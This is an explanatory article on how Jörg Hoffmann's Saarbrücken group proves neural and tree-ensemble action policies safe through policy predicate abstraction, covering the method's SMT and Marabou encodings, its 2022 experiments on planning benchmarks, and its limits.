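# Jörg Hoffmann's group on verifying neural action policies by predicate abstraction

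## Safety of a learned policy, and predicate abstraction without the network

An action policy is a function that picks an action in every state of a system. For a truck, it might choose between accelerating, braking and loading, and for a sliding puzzle, it chooses the next tile to move. Increasingly, this function is a neural network. The network is trained in advance, so choosing an action at run time takes only one evaluation, which is attractive when decisions must be made quickly. Safety verification aims to prove whether such a network can ever steer the system from a possible start state into an unsafe state.

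Jörg Hoffmann is a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. Hoffmann works on AI planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing courses of action, and lists trusted AI as a recent focus in a profile at the research centre SFB 1102. Hoffmann and the doctoral student Marcel Vinzent presented a first method for this kind of proof at a workshop (Vinzent and Hoffmann 2021). The full version, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, appeared under the same title, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, in 2022 at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. The group works on this problem because neural policies can perform very well but are "fundamentally opaque and come without any guarantees" (Vinzent 2026). The quotation is from the page of the 2026 seminar *Trusted AI Planning*, which Vinzent organises and Hoffmann supervises with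 Daniel Höller.

### One decision and a whole run

Most tools for verifying neural networks check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and illustrate it with a robot that reads distances from a lidar sensor and moves forward, left or right. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the designer defines a small region of inputs around that reading to allow for sensor noise, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region makes the network choose "forward". This check ignores the robot's motion, but it is still NP-hard for networks built from ReLU neurons (units that output max(x, 0)), and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

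A step-wise query also presupposes that somebody knows which action is unsafe in which state, and over a longer run often nobody does. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark in which a truck on a line of cells can change its speed by one unit per step and must not drive past either end. At speed 5 the truck needs at least five steps to stop, so accelerating may look harmless in the state where it happens and still make the overrun inevitable.

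Multi-step verification checks whether any run of the policy in its environment, of any length, reaches an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors compound. They find that step-wise tools are mature and multi-step tools much less so. Their table of methods has only three multi-step entries, none of which is the Saarland method, and there are no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods.

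The whole-run problem is harder for two reasons, which compound each other. First, ten variables with six values each already give more than 60 million states, and each further variable multiplies that number by six. Second, working out what the network does across a set of states is one of the NP-hard queries just described, and a proof about whole runs needs a great many of them.

Much of the existing work on whole runs comes from control engineering, where the network outputs real numbers, such as a steering angle, that feed into a continuous function describing how the state evolves. Researchers have treated linear functions, Lipschitz-continuous ones (where a change in the input produces at most a proportional change in the output) and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Vinzent (2022), in a dissertation abstract with the same title as the ICAPS paper,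 explains that translating a network with smooth neurons into a hybrid system allows a broad range of applications but only an approximate analysis, whereas the linear pieces of a ReLU network permit an exact one.

In the Saarland setting, by contrast, the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, the state variables are bounded integers, and one action may have several possible outcomes. The method doesn't limit the length of a run, unlike bounded model checking, which examines paths only up to a fixed number of steps. In the earlier papers, outcomes are either possible or impossible, with no probabilities attached. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, add probabilities and still allow runs of any length.

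### States, operators, policies

Vinzent and colleagues describe a system by a triple ⟨V, L, O⟩. V is a set of state variables, each ranging over a bounded interval of integers, and a state gives a value to every variable. L is a set of action labels. O is a set of operators, and an operator is itself a triple (g, l, u):

- the guard g is a linear constraint such as x ≥ y, or a Boolean combination of such constraints, and says where the operator is applicable;
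- l is a label from L;
- the update u gives some of the variables new values through linear expressions such as x − 1, and leaves the others alone.

A transition (s, l, s′) exists exactly when some operator with label l has a guard that holds in s and an update that turns s into s′. Since s′ must also be a state, an update that would push a variable out of its interval yields no transition. The state space Θ consists of all states and these transitions.

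Planning researchers don't usually distinguish labels from operators, but the distinction is useful here. Operators that share a label but have different guards let one action work differently in different situations. If two operators with the same label are applicable in the same state, the action has more than one possible outcome. In the truck benchmark, for example, deceleration can fail. This can be modeled with two operators labeled "decelerate", one that lowers the speed by one unit and one that changes nothing. The policy selects only the label and doesn't control which of the two operators takes effect.

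A policy π is a function from states to labels. The policy-restricted state space Θ^π is Θ without the transitions whose label differs from the one π selects. For a neural policy, the network has one input per state variable and one output per label, and the policy selects the label with the highest output. That label may be inapplicable, in which case the run stops.

A safety property is a pair (φ₀, φ_U), where the constraint φ₀ describes the start states and φ_U the unsafe ones. The policy is safe if no state satisfying φ_U is reachable in Θ^π from any state satisfying φ₀. This is a worst-case notion, so a policy is unsafe if even one sequence of failed brakes from one start state leads to an unsafe state, however improbable that start state and sequence are. Safety does not require the policy to succeed at its task, so a policy that never moves the truck may be safe but useless.

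### Testing

Hoffmann's group both searches for unsafe runs and tries to prove that there are none. For testing, *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) counts a state as a bug only if some other policy does better from there, which excludes unavoidable failures. Deciding this exactly can be as hard as planning itself, so the framework uses test oracles, criteria that confirm some bugs and miss others. In one planning domain, Scanalyzer, the policy under test solved all 50 benchmark instances, yet on average 28.5 per cent of the test states generated from those instances were solvable states from which the policy failed to reach the goal. Jain and colleagues extended the idea to safety, in three stages. First, a fuzzer simulates the policy and steers the chance outcomes towards danger. Oracles then search for a safe alternative policy from the states along an unsafe run.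 Finally, fault analysis works backwards to the decision that led from a state where safety was still attainable to one where it might not be. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state 27 steps earlier, as it turned a corner, is already a bug under the definition, but the fault is the decision to accelerate. Their best algorithm found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs.

A single unsafe run proves that a policy is unsafe, and an engineer can replay the run to see how. Failing to find one does not prove the policy safe, because a proof has to cover all runs. In Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, none of the five fuzzer configurations of Jain and colleagues found an unsafe run, although each made 1,000 attempts on every instance. The policies may be safe, or their unsafe runs may be rare, and more attempts of the same kind would not be guaranteed to show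 which.

### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction merges states into groups and searches the much smaller graph of groups. The technique goes back to work by Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi in 1997, and researchers have applied it to ordinary software, including C programs. The classical form analyses everything the system could do and involves no policy or neural network.

The user supplies a set P of predicates, each a linear constraint over the state variables that is either true or false in any given state. Two states belong to the same abstract state if every predicate has the same truth value in both. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, so three predicates reduce the 60 million states from the earlier example to at most eight. Adding predicates can split abstract states into smaller ones, until in the extreme each contains a single concrete state and the abstraction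 no longer reduces the number of states.

There is an abstract transition from A to A′ with label l if at least one concrete state in A has a transition with label l to a concrete state in A′. The two conditions of the safety property work the same way. An abstract state counts as a start state if it contains at least one state satisfying φ₀, and as unsafe if it contains at least one state satisfying φ_U.

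Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the rule with two variables, x and y, that range over the integers from 0 to 5. The only predicate is x ≥ y. One operator, which we can give the label "decrease", has the guard x ≥ y and the update x := x − 1. Is there an abstract transition from the states with x ≥ y to those with x < y? The question amounts to a conjunction of constraints, with x′ for the value of x after the action:

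x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y, 0 ≤ x, y, x′ ≤ 5.

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical combinations of constraints like these can be satisfied, routinely answers such questions. Here the answer is yes. The state x = y = 1 is a witness for the abstract transition, because the guard holds there and the action lowers x to 0, which is below 1.

Of the example's 36 states, 21 satisfy x ≥ y. In 15 of these, x is strictly greater than y, and the predicate still holds after "decrease". In five, from x = y = 1 to x = y = 5, the action leads to a state where x < y. The last one, x = y = 0, has no successor because x cannot fall below 0. The abstraction of the whole system is thus a graph with two nodes, x ≥ y and x < y. The first has a loop and an arrow to the second, which has no outgoing transitions because the guard fails there.

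The paper's example has no safety property, so we add one in which every state with x ≥ y is a start state and every state with x < y is unsafe. The abstraction then contains a path from a start state to an unsafe state. Without a policy to restrict its actions, the system is in fact unsafe, since it can go from x = y = 1 to x = 0, y = 1.

### Why a safe abstraction is a proof

The method is useful because if no unsafe abstract state is reachable, no unsafe state is reachable in the system, though the converse need not hold. Suppose the system has an unsafe run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from a start state to an unsafe state. Each sᵢ lies in exactly one abstract state Aᵢ. A₀ is an abstract start state because it contains s₀, and Aₙ is unsafe because it contains sₙ. By the existential rule, each concrete transition from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ gives rise to an abstract transition from Aᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁. So A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ is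 an unsafe path in the abstraction, and if no such path exists, the system has no unsafe run.

The argument holds for any length n. Because the abstract graph is finite, a search can explore all of it and so cover runs of every length.

An unsafe path in the abstraction does not imply that the system is unsafe, because it may be a path that no run of the system follows. The literature calls such a path spurious. Changing the start condition to y = 0 produces one in the x, y example. No action changes y, and x never drops below 0, so x < y never holds and the system is safe. But all the start states satisfy x ≥ y, so they share an abstract state with x = y = 1, and the arrow that this state witnesses is still there. The abstract path starts in one concrete state and then steps out of another, which no run can reach from the first.

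A second predicate, y ≥ 1, removes the false alarm. It separates the start states from all five states in which "decrease" crosses over. From the abstract state with x ≥ y and y < 1, the action now leads only back to the same state, which proves the system safe for runs of any length. An unsafe path in the abstraction is therefore inconclusive until someone checks whether a real run follows it, and the result depends heavily on the choice of predicates. In the 2022 paper, Vinzent and colleagues still supply the predicates by hand.

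With the original start condition, x ≥ y, no additional predicate can prove safety, because the system can actually reach an unsafe state. A policy could still be safe in that system if it never selects "decrease" in the five states where x and y are equal and positive. Classical predicate abstraction cannot show this, because it keeps the transition even if the policy never takes it.

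## Policy predicate abstraction and the test for a single abstract transition

Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) applies predicate abstraction to Θ^π, the state space that contains only the policy's own transitions, instead of to the full state space Θ. The abstract states stay the same, but there are fewer transitions between them. An abstract transition from A to A′ with label l exists only if some concrete state in A has a transition with label l into A′ and the policy selects l in that same state.

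Vinzent and colleagues turn this rule into one query per operator, the transition test. For two abstract states A and A′ and an operator (g, l, u), the test succeeds if there is a state s such that

- s belongs to A;
- the guard g holds in s, so the operator is applicable there;
- the update u leads from s to a state in A′;
- π(s) = l.

The same state must meet all four conditions. The test fails if the policy selects l in one state of A but the operator leads to A′ only from other states. An abstract transition with label l exists if the test succeeds for at least one operator with that label.

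The soundness proposition carries over from the classical case by the same argument, applied to Θ^π. If no unsafe abstract state is reachable from an abstract start state in the PPA, the policy is safe. An unsafe abstract path can still be spurious.

Vinzent and colleagues build only the part of the abstract graph reachable from the abstract start states. In principle, one could build the whole graph once and use it to answer any safety question about the policy. But a fixed policy with a fixed start condition often reaches only a small part of the state space, and the method would be impractical without that reduction in size.

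### One predicate is now enough

In the x, y example, let x ≥ y be the start condition and x < y the unsafety condition. Suppose there is a second label besides "decrease", called "stay", whose operator is always applicable and changes nothing, and that the policy is a small network that outputs ReLU(x − y) for "decrease" and a constant 0.5 for "stay". Since x and y are integers, the policy selects "decrease" exactly when x − y ≥ 1.

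x ≥ y still holds after each such "decrease", and the policy selects "stay" in the start states where x equals y. The abstraction therefore no longer has a transition from x ≥ y to x < y, and the single predicate x ≥ y is enough to prove the policy safe, although the unrestricted system is unsafe.

### The test as a formula

To run the transition test, Vinzent and colleagues translate the four conditions into a formula for an SMT solver. The first three give the same constraints as in classical predicate abstraction, and the fourth adds the network. For a "decrease" arrow from x ≥ y to x < y, the formula is the conjunction of

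x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y, 0 ≤ x, y, x′ ≤ 5,

b = x − y, h = ReLU(b), h > 0.5.

Here b is the input of the network's only neuron and h is its output. If x and y are integers, the first line forces x = y. Then b and h are both 0, so the last constraint fails and there is no arrow.

Larger networks need more constraints of the same kind. For each hidden neuron, one equation sets its input to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and another constraint sets its output to the input if the input is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. The output layer has only weighted sums. The final constraints require the output for l to be greater than every other output.

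The published encoding uses strict comparisons here. If two outputs tie for the highest value in some state, the formula excludes both labels there, although the policy selects one of them. For a policy with exact ties, a sound proof would need non-strict comparisons, which can only add transitions.

The two-case constraints make the formula hard to solve. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, handles them as ordinary either-or conditions. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, each a separate system of linear constraints. The largest policies in the 2022 paper have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so a single transition test can involve up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this worst case also occurs in practice, so the direct encoding works only for very small networks.

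Katz and colleagues instead propose the Reluplex algorithm, which is the basis of Marabou, the specialised solver that the Saarland group uses. Both build on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value is outside its bounds, simplex adjusts other variables to bring it back while keeping all equations true. If none of the variables that the value depends on can be adjusted to move it closer to its bounds, the constraints have no solution.

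This procedure represents each ReLU neuron with two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and the solver may temporarily violate the ReLU constraint between them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes the resulting loop in Marabou. The solver first looks for a solution to the linear constraints alone. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the solution also satisfies the ReLU constraints. If it doesn't, the solver splits the query in two. In one half, a neuron's input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the other, the input is at most 0 and the output is 0. The loop then repeats for each half. The original query is unsatisfiable if every branch ends without a solution.

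The solver splits cases lazily, only when it has to, and the bounds it derives along the way often make a split unnecessary. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if the solver can deduce that a neuron's input is at least 3, for instance, the neuron must be active. In the x, y example, the source abstract state guarantees x − y ≥ 0, so h always equals x − y and no two-case constraint remains. The current version, described in *Marabou 2.0* (2024), records whether each neuron is active, inactive or undecided, and restores that record whenever the search backtracks.

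Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons, and proved several properties of them. Earlier methods had handled networks about a tenth of that size. Each proof concerns a single decision, whereas PPA requires an answer for every candidate abstract transition the search encounters.

### Avoiding the exact test

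Marabou also computes with real numbers, while the state variables are integers. The obvious way to get an exact answer is therefore to call Z3 on the full formula, but Vinzent and colleagues try to avoid this wherever a query that needs less computation gives the answer.

Each part of the transition test is a necessary condition, so if one part fails, the whole test fails. The classical transition test leaves out the network and is fast. The applicability test is also fast and checks whether the operator's guard holds in some state in A. If it doesn't, the algorithm can skip this operator for every A′. The selection test includes the network but not the operator, and checks whether the policy selects l in some state in A. If this test fails, the algorithm can skip all operators with label l. In the example, ReLU(x − y) is 0 wherever x < y, so one selection test rules out "decrease" in that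 abstract state. A combined test checks whether A contains a state in which the guard holds and the policy selects l.

Continuous relaxation lets the state variables take real values, so that Marabou can answer any of the queries that involve the network. If no real solution exists, no integer solution exists either, which rules out the abstract transition. If a real solution exists, there may still be no integer solution, so the test is inconclusive.

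Writing the constraints differently can change the result of the relaxed test. With x′ < y as above, the test succeeds in the example because x = 1.75 and y = 1 give x′ = 0.75 and h = 0.75, which is more than 0.5. For integers, however, x′ < y is equivalent to x′ ≤ y − 1, and Vinzent and colleagues use this second form when they negate predicates in the 2021 workshop version. The constraints then force x = y even for real numbers, so Marabou can rule out the arrow without help.

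After a successful relaxed test, Z3 must solve the exact formula, but it can use the bounds Marabou has derived. If the bounds show that a neuron's input is never positive, the formula can set its output to 0, and if the input is never negative, the formula can set the output equal to the input. The bounds cover all real-valued candidates and therefore all integer ones, so this simplification excludes no solutions. Each neuron fixed this way halves the number of case combinations.

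The last technique, branch and bound, does not use Z3 for queries that involve the network. If Marabou returns an integer solution, the exact test has succeeded. If some state variable v has a non-integer value α, the algorithm calls Marabou twice more, once with the added constraint v ≤ ⌊α⌋ (α rounded down) and once with v ≥ ⌈α⌉ (α rounded up). It repeats this until it finds an integer solution or every branch is unsatisfiable. It only needs to check the source state for non-integer values, because the updates turn integers into integers. The procedure terminates because each variable has a bounded range, and its answer is exact.

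Suppose a policy has one integer state variable x between 0 and 5 and two labels. The first label has the output ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 2.5), and the second has the constant output 0.1. The first output is 0 up to x = 2, rises to 0.5 at x = 2.5, falls back to 0 at x = 3, and keeps falling. It exceeds 0.1 only between 2.1 and 2.9. A relaxed selection test for the first label, which allows fractional values of x, therefore succeeds, for example with x = 2.5. The branch x ≤ 2 fails because the output is 0 throughout, and the branch x ≥ 3 fails because the output is never positive. The policy therefore never selects the first label in any integer state. Marabou needs no case split in either branch, because both neurons are inactive for x ≤ 2 and both are active for x ≥ 3.

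One can also stop after the relaxed test and keep every abstract transition that passes it. The resulting graph may contain transitions that no integer state supports, which makes false alarms more likely, but it omits none that are supported, so a proof of safety in it remains valid.

### Expanding an abstract state

The search for unsafe abstract states repeats one operation, which computes all outgoing transitions of an abstract state A. The 2022 version proceeds as follows:

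1. For each label l, run the selection test, first relaxed and then exact. If either fails, go on to the next label.
2. For each operator with label l, run the applicability test without the network, and then the combined test, again first relaxed and then exact. If any of them fails, go on to the next operator.
3. Enumerate the abstract states A′ that the operator might lead to.
4. For each A′, run the classical transition test, the relaxed transition test and the exact one. If all succeed, add the transition from A to A′ with label l.

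Only the exact transition test at the end is necessary. The others are optional and save time only if they fail often enough to make up for their own runtime.

The third step is harder than it looks because applying an operator to different states in A may lead to different abstract states, whereas in an ordinary search the operator and state determine the successor. With n predicates, there are up to 2ⁿ candidates for A′. The algorithm goes through them by backtracking. It picks a predicate that has no truth value yet, sets it to true, continues with the remaining predicates, and later does the same with false. Each branch ends with a complete candidate, ready for the transition tests.

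Small SMT queries without the network keep this tree manageable. Before the enumeration starts, the algorithm checks for each predicate whether A and the operator already determine its value in the successor. Suppose the predicates are x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 4, and A contains the states where x is 2 or 3. After "decrease", x is 1 or 2, so x ≥ 4 must be false and only x ≥ 2 is open. This leaves two of the four candidates. During the enumeration, the algorithm also uses relations between pairs of predicates, which it computes once in advance. For example, if it sets x ≥ 4 to true, x ≥ 2 must also be true. Each value determined in one of these ways halves the rest of the tree.

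The search first finds the abstract start states by a similar enumeration, then expands each newly reached abstract state until no new ones appear. It doesn't stop at the first unsafe abstract state, because that state leaves safety unproven only for the start states with a path to it, and the finished graph may still prove others safe.

### Tree ensembles and formula networks

The definition of PPA does not require the policy to be a neural network. PPA can be applied to any policy for which some solver can decide the transition test, and a policy that is easier to query should be easier to verify.

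*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli et al., ECAI 2024) applies the method to tree ensembles. A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The policy has several trees for each label, adds up their numbers, and selects the label with the highest sum. To query such a policy, the group uses Veritas, a verification tool introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020). Veritas searches a region of inputs for the point that maximizes the difference between the desired label's sum and the highest competing sum. If the maximum is positive, the policy selects the desired label somewhere in the region.

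The region has to be a box, with a fixed lower and upper limit for each variable, and a constraint such as x ≥ y does not describe a box. To handle such a constraint, Jain and colleagues add a tree to the desired label for each combination of values that violates it. The tree contributes 0 everywhere except at that combination, where it contributes a penalty so large that the label cannot be selected. With x and y between 0 and 5, x ≥ y takes 15 such trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but the constraints in PPA usually involve few. Jain and colleagues also add the variables of the successor state as extra inputs to the ensemble and use auxiliary variables to encode "or" conditions.

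The tree ensembles in the experiments learned by imitating neural policies, and in almost all cases they chose nearly the same actions and reached the goal about as often. With one exception, they took less time to verify than their neural teachers, often by orders of magnitude. PPA proved several of them safe, some within seconds, while the verification of their teachers hit the 12-hour limit. Proving a tree ensemble safe does not prove that its teacher is safe. In a robot navigation task, tree ensembles that had learned from an unsafe neural policy were safe because they happened to turn in the last step before a wall, where the teacher drove on.

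The choice of solver matters as much as the choice of policy. On the same tree ensembles, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and the optimisation solver Gurobi, except on the smallest Blocksworld instances, where Gurobi was comparably fast. However, PPA may not be the best method for trees. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, a 2026 workshop paper by Schubert and Höller, also from Saarland, presents a method that uses no predicates. It represents sets of states exactly as binary decision diagrams, a compact graph format for Boolean functions. The incremental version settled 27 of 30 benchmark policies, compared with 26 for PPA with Veritas. On one policy for six blocks, it took 12 seconds, while PPA took 2,118.

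Formula neural networks are closer still to logic. Their first layer turns the state into true-or-false conditions, their hidden neurons combine these with "and" or "or", and a weighted sum of the results gives each action a score. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) verify these networks with PPA too, including the automatic predicate refinement that the group added in 2023. They replace Marabou with Z3 because the networks have no ReLU neurons.

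Their experiments cover 26 benchmarks with a limit of 24 hours each. The formula networks again learned from neural teachers, using either the teacher's chosen actions or its numerical scores for all actions. The results below are for networks whose input conditions come from the planning model.

| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs ending in failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
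|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks, trained on actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks, trained on scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

PPA thus reached a verdict on 5 neural policies and on 12 or 16 formula networks. The comparison favours the formula networks somewhat, because Putrich and colleagues trained several per benchmark and counted the one with the best verification result. Most of the additional verdicts are "unsafe", and simple sampling also found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 teachers that timed out. The number of safety proofs did not rise above four. When PPA proved a formula network safe, it was sometimes much faster than on the teacher. In the two most extreme cases, the time fell from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43.

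## The 2022 experiments, how far the method scaled, and what "safe" meant

The 2022 ICAPS experiments tested PPA on ordinary neural policies, with predicates the researchers chose by hand. No established benchmarks or competing tools existed for this problem, so Vinzent and colleagues adapted four planning domains, trained policies for them and programmed two competing methods.

### Four domains

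Vinzent and colleagues describe the domains in detail in a technical report that accompanies the paper:

- In Racetrack, a car must not crash into a wall, starting from any of 1,000 randomly chosen states. All actions are deterministic, because if every action could fail, a crash would always be possible.
- In Blocksworld, the policy restacks 6 or 8 blocks, and a state is unsafe if all the blocks are on the table at once. A move can fail, which raises a counter for the cost of moving that block. At the start, each block sits on the table or on a block with a higher number, so a starting arrangement is just a division of the blocks into stacks. Without the unsafe one, there are 202 arrangements of 6 blocks and 4,139 of 8.
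- In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles slide on a 3 × 3 board, and one randomly chosen tile must never reach one randomly chosen position. Moves can fail here too, with the same kind of cost counter. There are 4,900 starting arrangements.
- In Transport, a truck delivers 15 packages along a line of 10 locations. The last stretch is a bridge, which the truck must not cross with more than one package on board. The truck and packages start on the near side, in any of more than 11.7 million states.

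For each instance, the group trained three policies with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action. Goal states earned a positive reward and unsafe states a negative one. The networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Networks with many actions often selected inapplicable ones, so the planning models use only a few action labels, each shared by many operators. For example, an 8-puzzle policy chooses only among left, right, up and down.

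Some of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies take move costs into account, and others ignore them. Cost-aware policies are more natural, but verifying them was sometimes infeasible, so the published results for 8 blocks cover only policies that ignore costs.

Every predicate compares one variable with a threshold, as in v ≥ 4. The group began with a few predicates and kept halving the intervals between thresholds until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable, which makes the abstraction exact. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, the group added predicates about move costs last because they matter least for safety. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

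### Five variants of the algorithm

The five variants differ in how they carry out the transition test:

| Variant | Relaxed test with Marabou | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No | Z3 |
| Mar+Z3 | Yes | Z3 |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | Yes | Z3, with neurons fixed by Marabou's bounds |
| BnB(Mar) | Yes | Branch and bound around Marabou |
| Mar | Yes | None |

Base, the plain SMT approach, finished the abstraction in only a few cases. The relaxed test improved on this considerably, but Mar+Z3 was still slow. Fixing neurons in advance sometimes helped a lot, as in Racetrack. The decisive step was to stop using Z3 for queries that involve the network. BnB(Mar) does this, still computes the exact abstraction, and was only slightly slower than Mar, which skips the exact test.

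These runs left out the optional selection tests and the applicability tests that involve the network. In separate experiments, the extra tests sometimes saved time with large predicate sets, but with small ones they usually took longer than the work they avoided.

### Why more predicates can mean less work

The runtime need not keep rising as predicates are added, even though each new one can double the number of abstract states. More predicates make each abstract state smaller, so a query covers a smaller region of the network's inputs and is easier to answer. They also make the abstraction more precise, so the search follows fewer spurious transitions.

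In Blocksworld, the best balance was at 40 per cent of the full predicate set in one instance and 56 per cent in the other. At exactly these sizes, the predicates describe the positions of the blocks completely and leave out the move costs. Any further predicate splits abstract states by cost, which is not part of the safety property.

The group also ran classical predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy. Its queries are easier because they contain no network, but its search must follow every applicable action. In Racetrack, PPA was slower than the classical method with small and medium-sized predicate sets and faster with larger ones. Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle showed a similar pattern. In Transport, PPA was extremely slow with small predicate sets, and the gap narrowed as the sets grew.

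Verifying a system together with its neural policy can thus take less time than analysing the system alone. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this depends on the small size of their networks. The classical method could not have proved these systems safe, because without a policy all four domains allow unsafe runs.

### What the group proved

In Blocksworld, once the abstraction included all the predicates unrelated to cost, PPA proved every abstract start state safe, and therefore the policies as a whole. In the 8-puzzle, the predicates unrelated to cost were enough to prove 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, and many of these needed fewer. For the other 61, the abstraction still contained an unsafe path, which could be real or spurious.

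In Racetrack, PPA proved nothing until the predicate set was complete, by which point the abstraction no longer simplified anything. Explicit enumeration, the first competing method, works better there. It lists all start states, runs the policy from each and follows every possible outcome. This took less than a second per Racetrack policy but ran out of memory on every other benchmark.

The second competitor, bounded model checking, uses a solver to check whether an unsafe path of one step exists, then of two steps, and so on. The formula contains one copy of the network per step, so it soon becomes too large. The entries below are for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, in that order.

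| Benchmark | Steps in shortest unsafe path found | Seconds to find it | Steps checked within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3 / 3 / 3 | 37 / 40 / 317 | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | none | – | 6 / 5 / 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | none | – | 5 / 5 / 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 2 / none / none | 73 / – / – | 7 / 3 / 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | none | – | 3 / 3 / 0 |
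| Transport | 1 / 1 / none | 57 / 20,548 / – | 2 / 1 / 0 |

Bounded model checking found some short unsafe paths within minutes, including a crash for every Racetrack policy. In a one-step unsafe path in Transport, the truck starts beside the bridge with too many packages already loaded and drives across. But on Blocksworld, bounded model checking ruled out only unsafe paths of up to four to six steps in 12 hours, while PPA ruled out unsafe paths of every length.

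The comparison has weaknesses. The group wrote both competitors, and only PPA depended on predicates that people had chosen with the domain in mind. A comparison with the established model checker nuXmv followed in 2023.

### Limits of the method

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) survey 18 papers in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* and judge that PPA has "a limited applicability". They object that it requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment, which it still does. They also criticise the manual choice of predicates, but note that the group had since automated it. Their last objection is that most of the speed-ups apply only to ReLU networks. This was still true of the neural policies in the group's 2024 experiments, although PPA also works with other solvers, such as those used for tree ensembles and formula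 networks.

Needing the policy's weights is a minor obstacle for developers who verify their own policy, but needing a formal model is more serious because a proof covers only what the model describes. The Racetrack model, for example, checks for a collision only where a move ends, so a safety proof would not rule out a car passing through a thin wall and landing on the other side.

Mazouni and colleagues discuss an alternative, deep statistical model checking, which Hoffmann helped to develop. It treats the network as a black box, using only its decisions. However, it also requires a formal model, and it produces statistical estimates from simulated runs instead of a proof.

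Network size is a further limit. The largest policies from 2022 have 128 hidden neurons. An 8-puzzle policy of that size, with nine positions as inputs and four moves as outputs, has about 5,000 weights and biases. Tools that check single decisions are tested on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters. The competition also includes the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex experiments. Three tools answered all 186 queries about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. When the benchmark was new, some of these queries took days or didn't finish.

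But parameter counts exaggerate the gap. Each competition query concerns one region of inputs, which can be tiny. Some queries for the largest network, an image classifier, vary only a single pixel. PPA requires an answer for every candidate transition, and with few predicates a single query may cover much of the state space. The competition's cersyve benchmark is a closer comparison. In it, tools must determine whether a learned safety certificate for a control system holds throughout a bounded state space. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, about as many as the Saarland policies, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

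Vinzent and colleagues suggested in 2022 that other network verifiers might speed up PPA. The leading tools of 2026 run on graphics processors, and Marabou did not enter that year's competition. Any replacement would have to be reliable, because wrongly ruling out a single real transition can invalidate the whole proof. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner.

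### Safe because it stops

A policy can be safe under the 2022 definition simply because it gets stuck, since a run ends when the policy selects an inapplicable action. For example, a Transport policy that always tried to unload an empty truck would count as safe because the truck would never reach the bridge.

Practitioners often prevent this with applicability filtering, which lets the policy choose only among actions that can be executed in the current state. The 2022 version of PPA didn't support filtering, because filtering makes the SMT formulas much more complex. Vinzent and Hoffmann added it in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (2024). Under their rule, the policy selects the label with the highest output among those that have at least one applicable operator. The run stops only if no label qualifies.

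In the SMT formula, the condition that compares label l with each other label l′ then becomes:

output of l > output of l′, or l′ is inapplicable.

In the x, y example, the filtered policy selects "stay" if 0.5 > h or x < y, since "decrease" is inapplicable when x < y. This "or" adds another case distinction to those for the ReLU neurons. With several operators per label, the condition becomes more complicated, because l′ is inapplicable only if the guards of all its operators fail. A guard with several constraints fails if any of them is false.

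Marabou accepts an "or" only as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of linear constraints. A direct translation needs one alternative for every way of choosing one constraint to be false in each operator's guard. With 8 blocks, the label for one block has 15 operators, not counting the copies for failed moves: seven put another block on top of it, seven lift it off another block, and one picks it up from the table. If each guard had three constraints, there would be 3¹⁵ alternatives, or more than 14 million.

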